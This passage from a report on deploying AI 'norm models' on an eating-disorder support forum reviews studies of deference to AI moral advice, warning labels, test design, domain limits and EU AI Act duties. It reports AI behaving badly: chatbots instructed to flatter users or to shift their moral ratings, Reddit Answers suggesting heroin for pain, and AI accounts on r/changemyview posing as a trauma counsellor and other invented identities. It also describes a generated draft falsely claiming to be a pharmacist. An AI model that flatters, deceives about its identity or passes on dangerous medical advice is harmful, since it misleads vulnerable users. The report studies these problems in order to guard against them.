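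In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier makes the same point about soundness. His team found that language models have a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas and, unlike people, tend to favour yes or no. Readers who see one polished answer at a time would be unlikely to notice either bias.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked whether people would choose such advice if they knew its source. They used dilemmas from the same column, divided 642 people into three groups, and compared GPT-4 with the columnist:

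- Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred a human adviser.
- After reading both answers with the sources named, 53.2% preferred the human's.
- After reading both with the sources hidden, 46.3% preferred the human's.

Naming the source therefore shifted preferences by about 7 points. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the question also changed. The first group chose which adviser they would rather hear from, while the others chose which answer would be more useful to the person asking. Even so, a forum shouldn't take members' stated dislike of machine advice as evidence that they will ignore a draft once they read it.

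A single conversation may also have lasting effects. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average rating for acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up.

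Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. Ratings in the control condition barely changed, but they started near the midpoint on average, so they would have shown little drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as an explanation, but a larger study that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, which a norm model usually doesn't do. The result is still a good reason for a deployer to ask its questions again after two weeks.

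### Whether a warning reduces the influence

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of warnings. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. The first group's banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second group's warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group's added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

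The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but didn't reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The paper's abstract concludes that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection". The evidence for the gap between perception and influence is good, but it doesn't show that warnings have no influence at all. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. For the strongest warning, the estimated reduction in people's belief that they were right was 0.09, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so an effect large enough to matter is still possible. For willingness to repair the conflict, the same warning's confidence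 interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more.

Ibrahim and colleagues also note that warnings from fact-checkers do reduce belief in false content. They suggest that flattery may be harder to discount because it concerns the user herself, whereas a fact-check concerns a claim about the world. A norm model's output could be a claim about the world, such as "members usually recommend this supplement", or about the user, such as "members would say you were in the right".

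None of these experiments showed people a norm model's output or compared a model's verdict alone with a breakdown of how a community would vote. A forum that wants to know how its display affects its members will have to run the test itself.

### A test the forum can run

The forum first needs some cases that members could reasonably disagree about. One might be whether it was wrong for a member to tell a friend's parents that the friend had relapsed. Each participant reads a case, gives a verdict and rates her confidence. She then sees one of four screens, chosen at random, before answering again:

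- **No output:** she does a neutral task, such as choosing a topic for the case.
- **Verdict:** "It wasn't wrong."
- **Split:** "We predict that 70% of members would say it wasn't wrong and 30% would say it was."
- **Split plus disclaimer:** the same split, followed by "This is a prediction of votes. Nobody has checked whether the majority is right."

The no-output group is essential because some people change their answers just because they are asked twice, as 5.3% did in Chen and colleagues' control group. Comparing the verdict with the split shows whether the wording affects people's answers. Delphi's wording changed from "says" to "speculates", but the effect of that change was not measured. Comparing the last two screens shows whether the disclaimer has any additional effect.

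The main outcome should be movement towards the model's output. Chen and colleagues' definition of weakening doesn't quite capture this. If the model predicts that most members agree with a participant and she becomes less sure, her judgment has weakened but she hasn't deferred. The forum should record whether each change went towards the output or away from it, and include people who became surer because the output matched their view.

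People may move towards the model's output because they thought about it and found it persuasive, rather than because they treat it as an authority. To tell these apart, the forum can add questions with known answers, such as whether a particular claim about nutrition is true, including some that the model gets right and some that it gets wrong. If members who initially disagree with the model switch to its answer 30% of the time when it is right and 28% of the time when it is wrong, they are following it almost blindly. If the figures are 30% and 5%, they are mostly checking its answers against something else they know.

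For moral cases without known answers, the forum can borrow Krügel and colleagues' method. If two versions of the model give opposite outputs on a case, the forum can show one output to half the participants and the other to the rest, without having to invent either. If the two halves' final judgments differ, the output caused the difference.

Asking for a judgment first may make people defer less because they have already committed to an answer, unlike the newcomer who is about to binge when she reads the draft. To check, a random half of each group can skip the first question. For that half, the forum compares the final answers of people who saw different screens instead of measuring each person's change.

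If the model drafts replies, participants should also write or edit a reply, with the verdict and the split as labels beside the draft. The forum can count how often they send the draft unchanged, including when it contains an error that a careful reader would catch.

The main analysis should include everyone who sees a screen, even those who can't remember the label afterwards. The forum needs to know whether the disclaimer works on its members as a whole, and leaving these people out would show only whether it works on those who read it.

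Participants should know they are in a study and learn afterwards which outputs were wrong. The forum should keep the test out of live threads, because a randomly chosen screen could harm someone who needs help.

### How many judgments it takes

The number of judgments depends on the smallest difference the forum wants to be able to detect. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

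judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found, p₁ is 0.053 and p₂ is 0.159. The term in square brackets is 0.184 and the squared difference is 0.0112, so each group needs about 130 judgments. Their rates measure weakening rather than movement towards an output, so the forum should replace them with rates from a small pilot if it can.

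| Comparison | Judgments per group |
|---|---|
| 5.3% against 15.9% (no output against split) | about 130 |
| 5.3% against 8.3% (a smaller effect) | about 1,100 |
| 15.9% against 10.6% (a disclaimer removes half the split's effect) | about 640 |
| 15.9% against 12.9% (a disclaimer removes just over a quarter of it) | about 2,150 |

Showing that a disclaimer works takes far more data than showing that people need one. With 130 judgments in each group, the forum could probably detect the effect of the split, but it would usually miss even a disclaimer that removed half of that effect. A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the disclaimer doesn't work. If the true rates were 5.3% and 8.3%, a test of this size would fail to detect the difference about five times in six.

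These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to be alike. If each participant judges m cases and the correlation between a participant's answers is r, the forum should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)r. With two cases each and a correlation of 0.2, the 130 judgments per group become 156, which requires 78 people. Comparing three screens with the control also raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by three corrects for this but raises the 130 to about 170.

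A four-group test that could detect a disclaimer removing half the effect would need roughly 1,540 people, even if each person judged two cases, and before any correction for multiple comparisons. That is about 15% of a forum with 10,000 members, and perhaps only 100 of those members vote. The forum could start with about 160 people in just the no-output and split groups. If seeing the split changes people's judgments a lot, the forum can assume that a disclaimer won't fix this until someone shows otherwise. The forum could run a larger test by recruiting outsiders, but they may care less about what the members think.

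The results apply only to the version that the forum tested. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* examines whether ChatGPT's ethical orientation changed between two recent versions, and a deployer should check for the same change after any update. A new version may also be more persuasive or just write with more confidence. At a minimum, the forum should repeat the smaller test after each major change to the model or the screen.

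### The split is an influence too

Reporting a split is more honest than giving a bare verdict, and the forum can choose it for its accuracy. But it still influences members' judgments. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the split alone produced more weakening than any other screen.

The influence can also build up. Suppose members divide 60 to 40 on a question, the forum shows everyone the split, and seeing it leads 10% of the minority and 3% of the majority to switch sides. The minority loses 4 points and gains 1.8, which leaves it at 37.8%. If the forum retrains the model on the new votes, members will see a slightly larger majority next time. After ten rounds at the same rates, the minority would be down to about 27%, even though nobody had offered a new argument.

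These rates are invented, and real people might react against the majority or stop paying attention. But the mechanism resembles one Huang describes for law, in which a rule changes people's moral judgments and so increases approval of the rule. Huang's experiment tested only whether a rule changes moral judgments.

To prevent this, the forum can collect training votes on a question only from members who haven't seen the model's output on it. It can also withhold predictions from a random group of members and compare their votes with everyone else's over time. If the two groups' votes diverge, the model is changing the norms it is supposed to describe.

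The forum could also hide the split until a member has given her own view or read an argument from each side. Krügel and colleagues recommend that chatbots offer arguments on both sides with a caveat, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could ask questions that help users reason. Both ideas are sensible, but neither experiment tested them, so the forum should test each in an additional group if it has enough participants.

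### What to disclose, and to whom

Even if a disclosure doesn't reduce deference, people need it to check the model, complain about it or decide not to use it. A user who is about to act on an output has time to read only a sentence or two. A member whose posts trained the model has different questions, including whether she agreed to that use, and an auditor needs the records that the disclosure summarizes.

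| What to disclose | User reading an output | Member whose posts the forum used | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | How many members voted, out of how many | Whether the data include her posts or votes | Participation by group, the share of votes from the busiest accounts, and removed posts |
| Dates | When the data end | The period the data cover | The date of every training run and update |
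| Agreement rate | How often predictions match votes on this kind of question | The same figure | Results by topic and group, compared with guessing |
| Dissent | The predicted split, or a note that members disagree | How the model treats minority votes | Splits for each group, and any divided cases left out of testing |
| Excluded uses | What nobody has checked, such as medical accuracy | Which decisions about her the forum won't base on the model | Code and logs that show whether the forum keeps to those limits |

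The auditor's column can form the basis of a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's data, performance and intended uses. The user's column is still necessary, because few people who read a draft reply will look up the documentation for the system that wrote it.

The agreement rate needs particularly careful wording, because "60% accurate" could mean either that the advice is right 60% of the time or that the model picks the more popular of two replies 60% of the time. A clearer version would be "In tests, this model picked the reply that members preferred 60% of the time; guessing gets 50%." For a verdict model, the user also needs to know how divided the voters were.

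For the eating disorder forum, the line beside a draft might read: "An AI wrote this to resemble replies that about 100 of our 10,000 members upvoted before June. No clinician has checked it." This is short enough to read, and the newcomer can see from it that the draft reflects the taste of a small group. The forum could put the agreement rate and the split, which the line omits, behind a link.

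A more detailed disclosure could make people defer to the model more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a false sense of understanding a system made people rely on it more. A figure such as "matches members 92% of the time" might reassure readers about the wrong thing. The forum should therefore test the exact wording it plans to publish, including the numbers.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

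Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The main aim of these transparency duties is for people to know when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The duties apply to AI systems and not to the underlying models, so a forum can't assume that they fall only on the company whose model it uses.

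Article 50(2) requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Generative systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, systems that are partly interactive and partly generative get the extra time only for this marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry adds that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a related code of practice, under which deployers must generally label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text.

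A notice that a draft comes from an AI would serve the main aim of Article 50, but the newcomer still wouldn't know whose approval the model learned from, how many members disagreed, or whether anyone had checked the advice. The notice is also very similar to the plain label that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, so a forum could meet the legal requirement without making its members any less likely to defer.

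Most of the duties cover only certain types of system. A model that scores posts in the background, without chatting to anyone or generating text, may fall outside them, but the forum should take legal advice before relying on that. Members are least likely to notice such a model, so the forum should tell them about it whether or not Article 50 applies.

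## Set limits by domain and add constraints from outside the community

Some drafts shouldn't reach the newcomer at all, even if the forum clearly labels where they came from. A *domain limit* is a rule that bars or restricts the model's use for certain subjects or decisions. To set one, the forum has to work out which questions its members' approval can answer.

### Three kinds of question

One test is to imagine that every member changed her mind overnight, and to ask whether the right answer would change with them.

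A community's acceptance can settle questions of tone, format and etiquette. If everyone on the eating disorder forum decided that warning lines should be in capitals, capitals would become the right way to write them. If the model predicts such a norm wrongly, the error makes a draft sound odd but does little other harm.

Community acceptance can't settle medical facts. Fasting after a binge is just as dangerous when every member believes it is safe. Acceptance also can't settle questions of rights, such as whether the forum may publish a member's private messages, because a right protects her even when everyone else would like to read them. Nor can it settle how members may treat outsiders. Members might all enjoy threads that mock named therapists, but those therapists have no say in what the community accepts.

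What members find supportive lies in between. If they stopped finding "you're not alone" comforting, the drafts should stop using it. But a comforting reply may not help someone recover, and votes can't show whether it does. Acceptance can therefore inform what the drafts say, but the forum needs other evidence about whether replies help people recover.

| What acceptance can do | Examples | What the model may do | What else the forum needs |
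|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | Warning lines, greetings, length of replies | Draft freely | A check that customs haven't changed |
| Inform the answer | Which replies members find supportive | Draft, with a label and regular review | Evidence of whether the replies help |
| Neither | Safety of fasting, privacy, treatment of outsiders | Nothing, or point to an outside source | Clinicians, the law, the people affected |

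The same words can belong in different rows on different forums. Gerard and Volkova point out that a question about weight loss calls for different responses in a medical advice forum, a peer support group and an academic discussion, even though the facts are the same. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill, 2019) gives the example of "keep up the weight loss!", which may be kind in a dieting community but reinforces dangerous behaviour in a pro-anorexia one. A list of banned phrases applied to both communities would misjudge the comment in one of them.

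A single reply can also mix all three kinds of question. Suppose a draft says "Oh love, I've been there. One bad evening doesn't undo your progress. Skip breakfast tomorrow and you'll be back on track." The greeting is a matter of tone, the second sentence offers support, and the third gives medical advice. A forum that sorted threads by topic would probably let this draft through because the thread is about a bad evening, not medicine, so the limit has to apply to what the draft recommends.

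### When an institution adopts a community's standard

Institutions sometimes decide that a community's view should count. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a jury in an obscenity case must ask whether "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The community's view is then part of the legal question, and an accurate prediction of it would be relevant evidence.

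The community's standard decides only part of the case, within limits that the community can't change. To be obscene, the work must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, state law must specifically define that conduct, and the work must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court overturned a Georgia jury's conviction of a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream film. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it added that a work's value doesn't depend on how well a local community accepts it.

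Negligence law treats custom in a similar way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm, and the owners argued that most tugs didn't carry radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, writing that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure".

Arbel (2025) quotes that line in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, which proposes that courts and regulators use language models to estimate what ordinary people find reasonable. He treated each new model session as a separate experimental subject and randomly assigned it one version of a scenario, so that no session could adjust its answer to match another's. In one of the three human studies he replicated, people judged someone who skipped a precaution much more harshly when 90% of others took it than when 10% did, and its cost hardly mattered.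 The models' answers followed the same pattern, even though legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits.

Arbel sorts legal standards in much the same way as the table above. He thinks models are most useful for descriptive standards, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. Other standards are normative, such as constitutional limits on police searches. A model shouldn't decide those, but its results could show that a judge who says "no reasonable person" would feel coerced is making a choice rather than reporting a fact. Negligence and consent are hybrids, so the model estimates public opinion and a person decides how much that estimate should count.

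He also found that the models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested amounts directly. They asked 26 models and about 250 people to give the reasonable quantity in 25 situations, while another 250 or so people gave the ideal quantity. They conclude that the models generally track human judgments, but some of the gaps are large:

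| What is a reasonable amount? | Median person | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

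Patel and colleagues chose these examples because the models seemed to favour governments and companies, so the rows aren't typical of all 25 questions. But a judge who had read only the general conclusion wouldn't know that the models' median on detention was nine times the public's. A deployer should therefore check a norm model separately on each kind of question it will answer.

The models' answers also varied less than people's did on most questions. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide, which turns a flexible standard into something like a fixed rule. Across the whole survey, their answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, but the differences rarely showed up on individual questions.

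Even a perfect estimate would not settle the detention question, since a limit on detention exists partly to protect people whom the public might be happy to lock up for longer. A forum can still borrow the structure of the *Miller* test. It could prohibit replies that members would find unkind, use the model only to estimate whether members would find a reply unkind, and write down the fixed limits that apply whatever the estimate.

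### A rule that overrides a measured preference

The Moral Machine website shows what happens when an outside rule conflicts with a preference that researchers have measured on a large scale. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), each visitor sees 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car is certain to kill one of two people or groups, and chooses who dies. The Moral Machine researchers analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 2.3 million participants.

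One of the strongest preferences was for sparing the young. The probability of sparing younger characters was 49 percentage points higher than for older ones, or roughly 75% against 25% when one side has to die. The preference was much weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian countries, so a carmaker that followed local opinion would program its cars differently in different places.

Germany had ruled this out before the results appeared. In June 2017 the government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules for such cars. Under these rules, according to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Asked in TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* whether a car should hit a child or an older person, commission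 member Christoph Lütge said it shouldn't decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

That reason doesn't depend on how many people would spare the child, so a larger survey couldn't refute it. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that the government adopted a plan to implement the rules that August. A 2021 law added the ban on weighing personal characteristics to the Road Traffic Act. The ban prevents the car from considering age but doesn't specify what it should do instead, and Paulo and colleagues still call the regulation of these dilemmas ambiguous.

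The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the survey forced people to choose. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this by adding the option of treating both lives equally. With only two options, 96.1% of participants preferred to save children over the elderly. With the third option, this fell to 22.2%, and 77.3% chose equality. The wording probably exaggerated the change, since the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing. When Bigman and Gray corrected this in a second study, 38.8% chose the young and 61.1% chose equality.

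The survey's researchers replied that more than half a million participants could adjust their results with a slider, including to a neutral middle position, and that the preference for the young remained strong. But those participants had just made a series of choices and may not have wanted to contradict themselves. It is also unclear whether people took equality to mean that the car should ignore age or that it should choose at random. The two have different consequences when one group is larger.

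If Bigman and Gray are right, most people agree with the commission, and the rule overrides a preference that the questionnaire partly created. Preference pairs have the same flaw, because a member who must pick the better of two drafts can't say that both are harmful. A forum that collects such comparisons should add a "neither" option before imposing any constraint, since members may already want that constraint.

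Other critics reject the whole exercise. The philosopher John Harris compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. He also objected to treating the snap judgments of uninformed survey respondents as public morality. Others say the dilemmas are too unrealistic, because real drivers never know for certain who will die.

Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong but think Harris goes too far. Democracies routinely let public preferences shape the law within constitutional limits, and studies haven't found that moral philosophers' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-authored the survey, says it was never meant to settle by polling what cars ought to do.

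They don't accept preferences that a majority directs against an identifiable minority. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes to spare the elderly, the young have good reason to reject the result. By the same reasoning, a forum most needs a constraint where the members who approve of something aren't the people it will harm.

### Adding principles to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting Delphi, their model of crowdworkers' moral judgments, with something other than more of the same data.

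The first version, Delphi+, received extra training on the visitors' questions that annotators had checked, many of which were about race, gender and other identities. In the human rights test, it disagreed with 0.7% of the statements, down from Delphi's 1.3%. When the statements used the "should have" wording, it disagreed with 0.1%.

Jiang and colleagues call this an approximation of a top-down constraint because they chose the topics. Crowdworkers still supplied the answers, so the approach can fix a mistake that most annotators would recognise, such as denying poor people the right to own property, but not a prejudice they share.

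Delphi-Hybrid uses explicit principles. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works in four steps:

1. It rephrases the event and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part, along with verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill".
3. It links the verdicts that logically conflict.
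4. It finds the most consistent overall set of verdicts and gives its answer.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions that visitors had used to trip up the website, and 2.0% less accurate on the ordinary test set. We should expect some loss on the ordinary test because it measures agreement with the crowdworkers, whose judgments the principles are meant to correct. An auditor can also see which rule or prediction contributed to the hybrid's answer, which is impossible with Delphi alone.

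But in this design a principle is only one consideration among many. In the bear example, the final answer was "neutral" even though one version of the rule against killing returned "negative". That seems right for the bear, but the design would be wrong for a forum that never wants a draft to recommend fasting after a binge, because enough approving predictions could outweigh the rule. The forum needs a veto, applied after the scoring, that no score can override.

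### Filters, blocked topics and sign-off

DGRO has no such veto. Gerard and Volkova say it imposes no outside constraints during training, so any correction has to come from filtering the data or from safety measures applied afterwards. They suggest combining density with outside constraints as future work.

*Data filtering* removes accepted replies that break a limit before anyone trains a model on them. This takes little effort and is worth doing. But even if the forum deletes every reply that recommends fasting, a draft that recommends it can still score well because its wording is close to that of the remaining warnings against fasting. The forum therefore has to check the drafts as well as the data.

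A *blocked topic* stops the model from answering certain questions or making certain recommendations, usually by having a second model classify each draft. Suppose the forum's model writes 2,000 drafts a week, of which 100 give medical advice. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest would stop 95 medical drafts and 76 harmless ones, and let five medical drafts through. The forum should weigh both errors when it sets the classifier's threshold, and someone should read a sample of the drafts it passes.

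The flagged drafts can go to a person for sign-off. At three minutes each, 171 drafts would take about eight and a half hours a week, and the reviewer would need to know enough about eating disorders to spot bad advice. A volunteer forum may not have anyone like that. In that case, discarding the flagged drafts would be safer than having a tired moderator approve them.

Sign-off also takes time that someone about to binge doesn't have. For urgent threads, the forum can alert a moderator and post a prewritten, clinician-approved message with contact details for a helpline. The message won't sound much like the community, but the newcomer won't have to rely on the model when its mistakes matter most.

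These limits come from different sources, so they need an order of priority. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of bounds for models that adapt to individual users. Restrictions that nobody may remove, such as legal ones, come first. The provider then sets its own restrictions and requirements, and users can tailor the model only within what remains. For a norm model, the community's norms would belong in the last tier. Members could make the drafts blunter or gentler, but they could not upvote the model into giving advice on fasting. The tiers determine which limit takes priority in a conflict, but not what each tier should contain or who approves it.

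Cura fills a feed by predicting how chosen curators would vote, and the work on it offers a way to check whether a community's taste has crossed a limit. He et al. found that curating this way roughly halved antisocial violations in one large community, and that choosing different curators could remove anti-LGBTQ+ posts from a large forum for teenagers. Curators who liked such posts could presumably use the same system to promote them.

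He and colleagues therefore propose a hidden test set of objectionable posts. A platform could run each community's model on the set and check whether it predicts that the curators would approve of them. The set has to stay hidden because a community that knew its contents could adjust its model to pass. The eating disorder forum could do the same with DGRO by checking whether any reply that praises starvation outranks ordinary accepted replies.

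A clean result is more informative when the test set is larger and more varied. If a model approves none of 50 objectionable posts, its true approval rate for such posts could still be about 6%. This follows from the rule of thumb that the upper 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 posts with none approved. Even then, the limit doesn't apply to types of harm that nobody thought to include.

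### Reddit Answers

After Reddit deployed Reddit Answers, an AI feature that answers questions by summarising posts on the site, it learned that the feature was missing one limit. Reddit Answers isn't strictly a norm model, because it draws on what members say and doesn't predict what they approve of. But like a norm model, it turns a community's talk into something that reads like advice.

In October 2025, 404 Media reported that the feature had suggested kratom, an unapproved herbal drug, and heroin to people interested in pain management. The heroin suggestion came from a user's post about their own experience. A moderator had warned about the problem after seeing such answers alongside discussions in a medical community. Moderators complained that they couldn't turn the feature off.

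Reddit told 404 Media that it had changed the feature so that related answers on sensitive topics would no longer appear on the pages where people read conversations. This topic block, added after the harm came to light, keeps the answers out of a doctor's thread, where they might seem to have the community's backing. But the change Reddit described affected where answers appear and didn't give moderators a way to turn the feature off.

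The original post about heroin may have been an honest account of one person's life. Other users could see who wrote it, read the replies and judge it in that context. The summary removed the context and presented heroin as an option for anyone in pain. A forum should test its limits on the system's output, even if it has no objection to the source posts.

### When scoring people becomes illegal

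Some limits aren't up to the forum. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned *social scoring* since 2 February 2025, for private companies as well as public authorities. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
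- treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A norm model that scores replies can easily become one that scores people if someone averages each member's scores.

| Use of the model | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Ranks draft replies | Outside it, since nobody receives a score |
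| Averages each member's scores over six months and shows low scorers' posts later in the feed | Depends on whether the treatment is justified and proportionate |
| Bans members for a year because their average is low | At serious risk, since an unusual writing style hardly justifies a ban |
| Gives the averages to an insurer, which raises low scorers' premiums | Prohibited, since the contexts are unrelated |

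The forum should get legal advice before doing anything in the second or third row. It can avoid most of the problem by not storing scores by member, which also prevents a later owner from finding a new use for them.

### Whose morality the limits impose

A serious objection to all these constraints is that they impose the majority's morality on communities that exist because the majority doesn't understand them. Jurgens and colleagues note that most abuse-detection tools don't account for community norms and so remove posts that members consider acceptable, which erodes trust in moderation. Rudeness and even slurs can express friendship within a group. On the eating disorder forum, a platform-wide filter against mentions of bingeing would block posts from the people the forum is meant to help.

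In a related argument, Gerard and Volkova favor learning from acceptance because outside annotators who decide what is appropriate for a marginal community may misrepresent it or do harm.

But Jurgens and colleagues also say that some communities' norms are unacceptable to the wider world, and give the example of r/fatpeoplehate, a Reddit forum whose members celebrated abuse of fat people. Respecting that community's norms would have harmed people outside it. Norms can also serve a dominant group within a community, so a platform that defers to "the community" may be siding with its most powerful members.

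Outside constraints can also restrain a majority rather than express its morality. The German rule protects older people from a preference that most Moral Machine participants expressed, and *Jenkins* protected a cinema manager from his neighbours.

The objection is strongest against limits that rest on distaste. Before adding a limit, the forum or platform should be able to say who would be harmed without it and how. "Members swear constantly" doesn't meet this standard, but "members tell people with anorexia to fast" does. Jurgens and colleagues recommend working with users and moderators as well as administrators and policymakers, and explaining to people which norm they have broken. Members are more likely to accept a limit if they know the reason for it.

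Naming the harm also helps keep the limit narrow. On a forum for people who use heroin, for example, members might explain how to test a batch for fentanyl. Blocking drugs as a topic would remove advice that could keep someone alive, but with no limit at all, the platform might pass on a popular but wrong claim about a safe dose. Members can't settle by voting whether the advice is correct, so the limit should require someone qualified in reducing drug harms to check it.

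## Arrange community consent, review and appeal

Someone has to approve these limits, hear complaints about them, and switch the model off if the limits fail. On a volunteer forum, the moderators do this unless the members arrange something else. In 2025, the members and moderators of one Reddit forum learned that a team of researchers had not consulted any of them.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

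People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies there and test whether the replies changed people's minds (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

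The forum bans AI-generated comments. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said the topic was important enough to justify it. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

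The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to block publication because it judged the study's insights important and its risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) said the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish and the university would review how it assesses such studies.

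The commission may have been right that few individuals came to serious harm, though one information scientist called the study among the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. But a Cornell researcher quoted by Retraction Watch described a harm to the forum itself, which may stop working if members can no longer trust that they are arguing with people. Checking each comment for harm wouldn't reveal this, because the damage comes from members learning that any comment might be fake.

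The moderators said they were happy to give data and help to researchers who approached them first, but they wouldn't accept outsiders manipulating members. They contrasted the Zurich study with work by OpenAI that used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias likewise call the Zurich experiment unethical while defending experiments that researchers conduct openly.

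The research on DGRO was acceptable by the moderators' standard. Gerard and Volkova tested their method on seven subreddits, including r/changemyview, but they used existing votes and posted nothing. A forum that lets the model reply to members is in a different position. The judges rewarded drafts for sounding like the community, so a draft that does well on this test could easily pass for a member's own post. One generated reply in the semaglutide thread included the claim that its writer was a pharmacist, though nobody had told the model to invent an identity.

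### Consent to what

Gerard and Volkova seem to take two positions on consent. They favour implicit signals partly because asking people to label posts raises "consent issues" and risks re-traumatising them, but they also want the community to consent before anyone deploys the model.

The positions are compatible because they concern consent to different things. An annotator agrees to do a task, which on an eating disorder forum means reading and comparing distressing posts. Learning from upvotes has the advantage of sparing everyone that task. But members also need to agree to what the forum does with the finished model, and their old upvotes can't count as that agreement.

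Skipping annotation can even make the second kind of consent harder to get. Annotators know that someone is building a model and can refuse to help. But a forum that trains on upvotes can have a working model before any member has heard of it, and by then the people who built it will want to use it.

Public access to the posts doesn't settle the matter either. *Beyond the Individual* (Zent, Yong and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of CaringBridge, a site where patients and carers post health updates. She recognised that researchers could use her public page without her consent, but she wanted the site to make sure they understood its values first.

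### Who can agree on behalf of 10,000 people

Zent and colleagues held nine workshops with 64 people from CaringBridge, Wikipedia, r/AskHistorians and InTheRooms, a site for people recovering from addiction. They asked how communities should make decisions about research. All four communities opposed deception in research, although ethics boards widely accept it when a study poses little risk to individuals.

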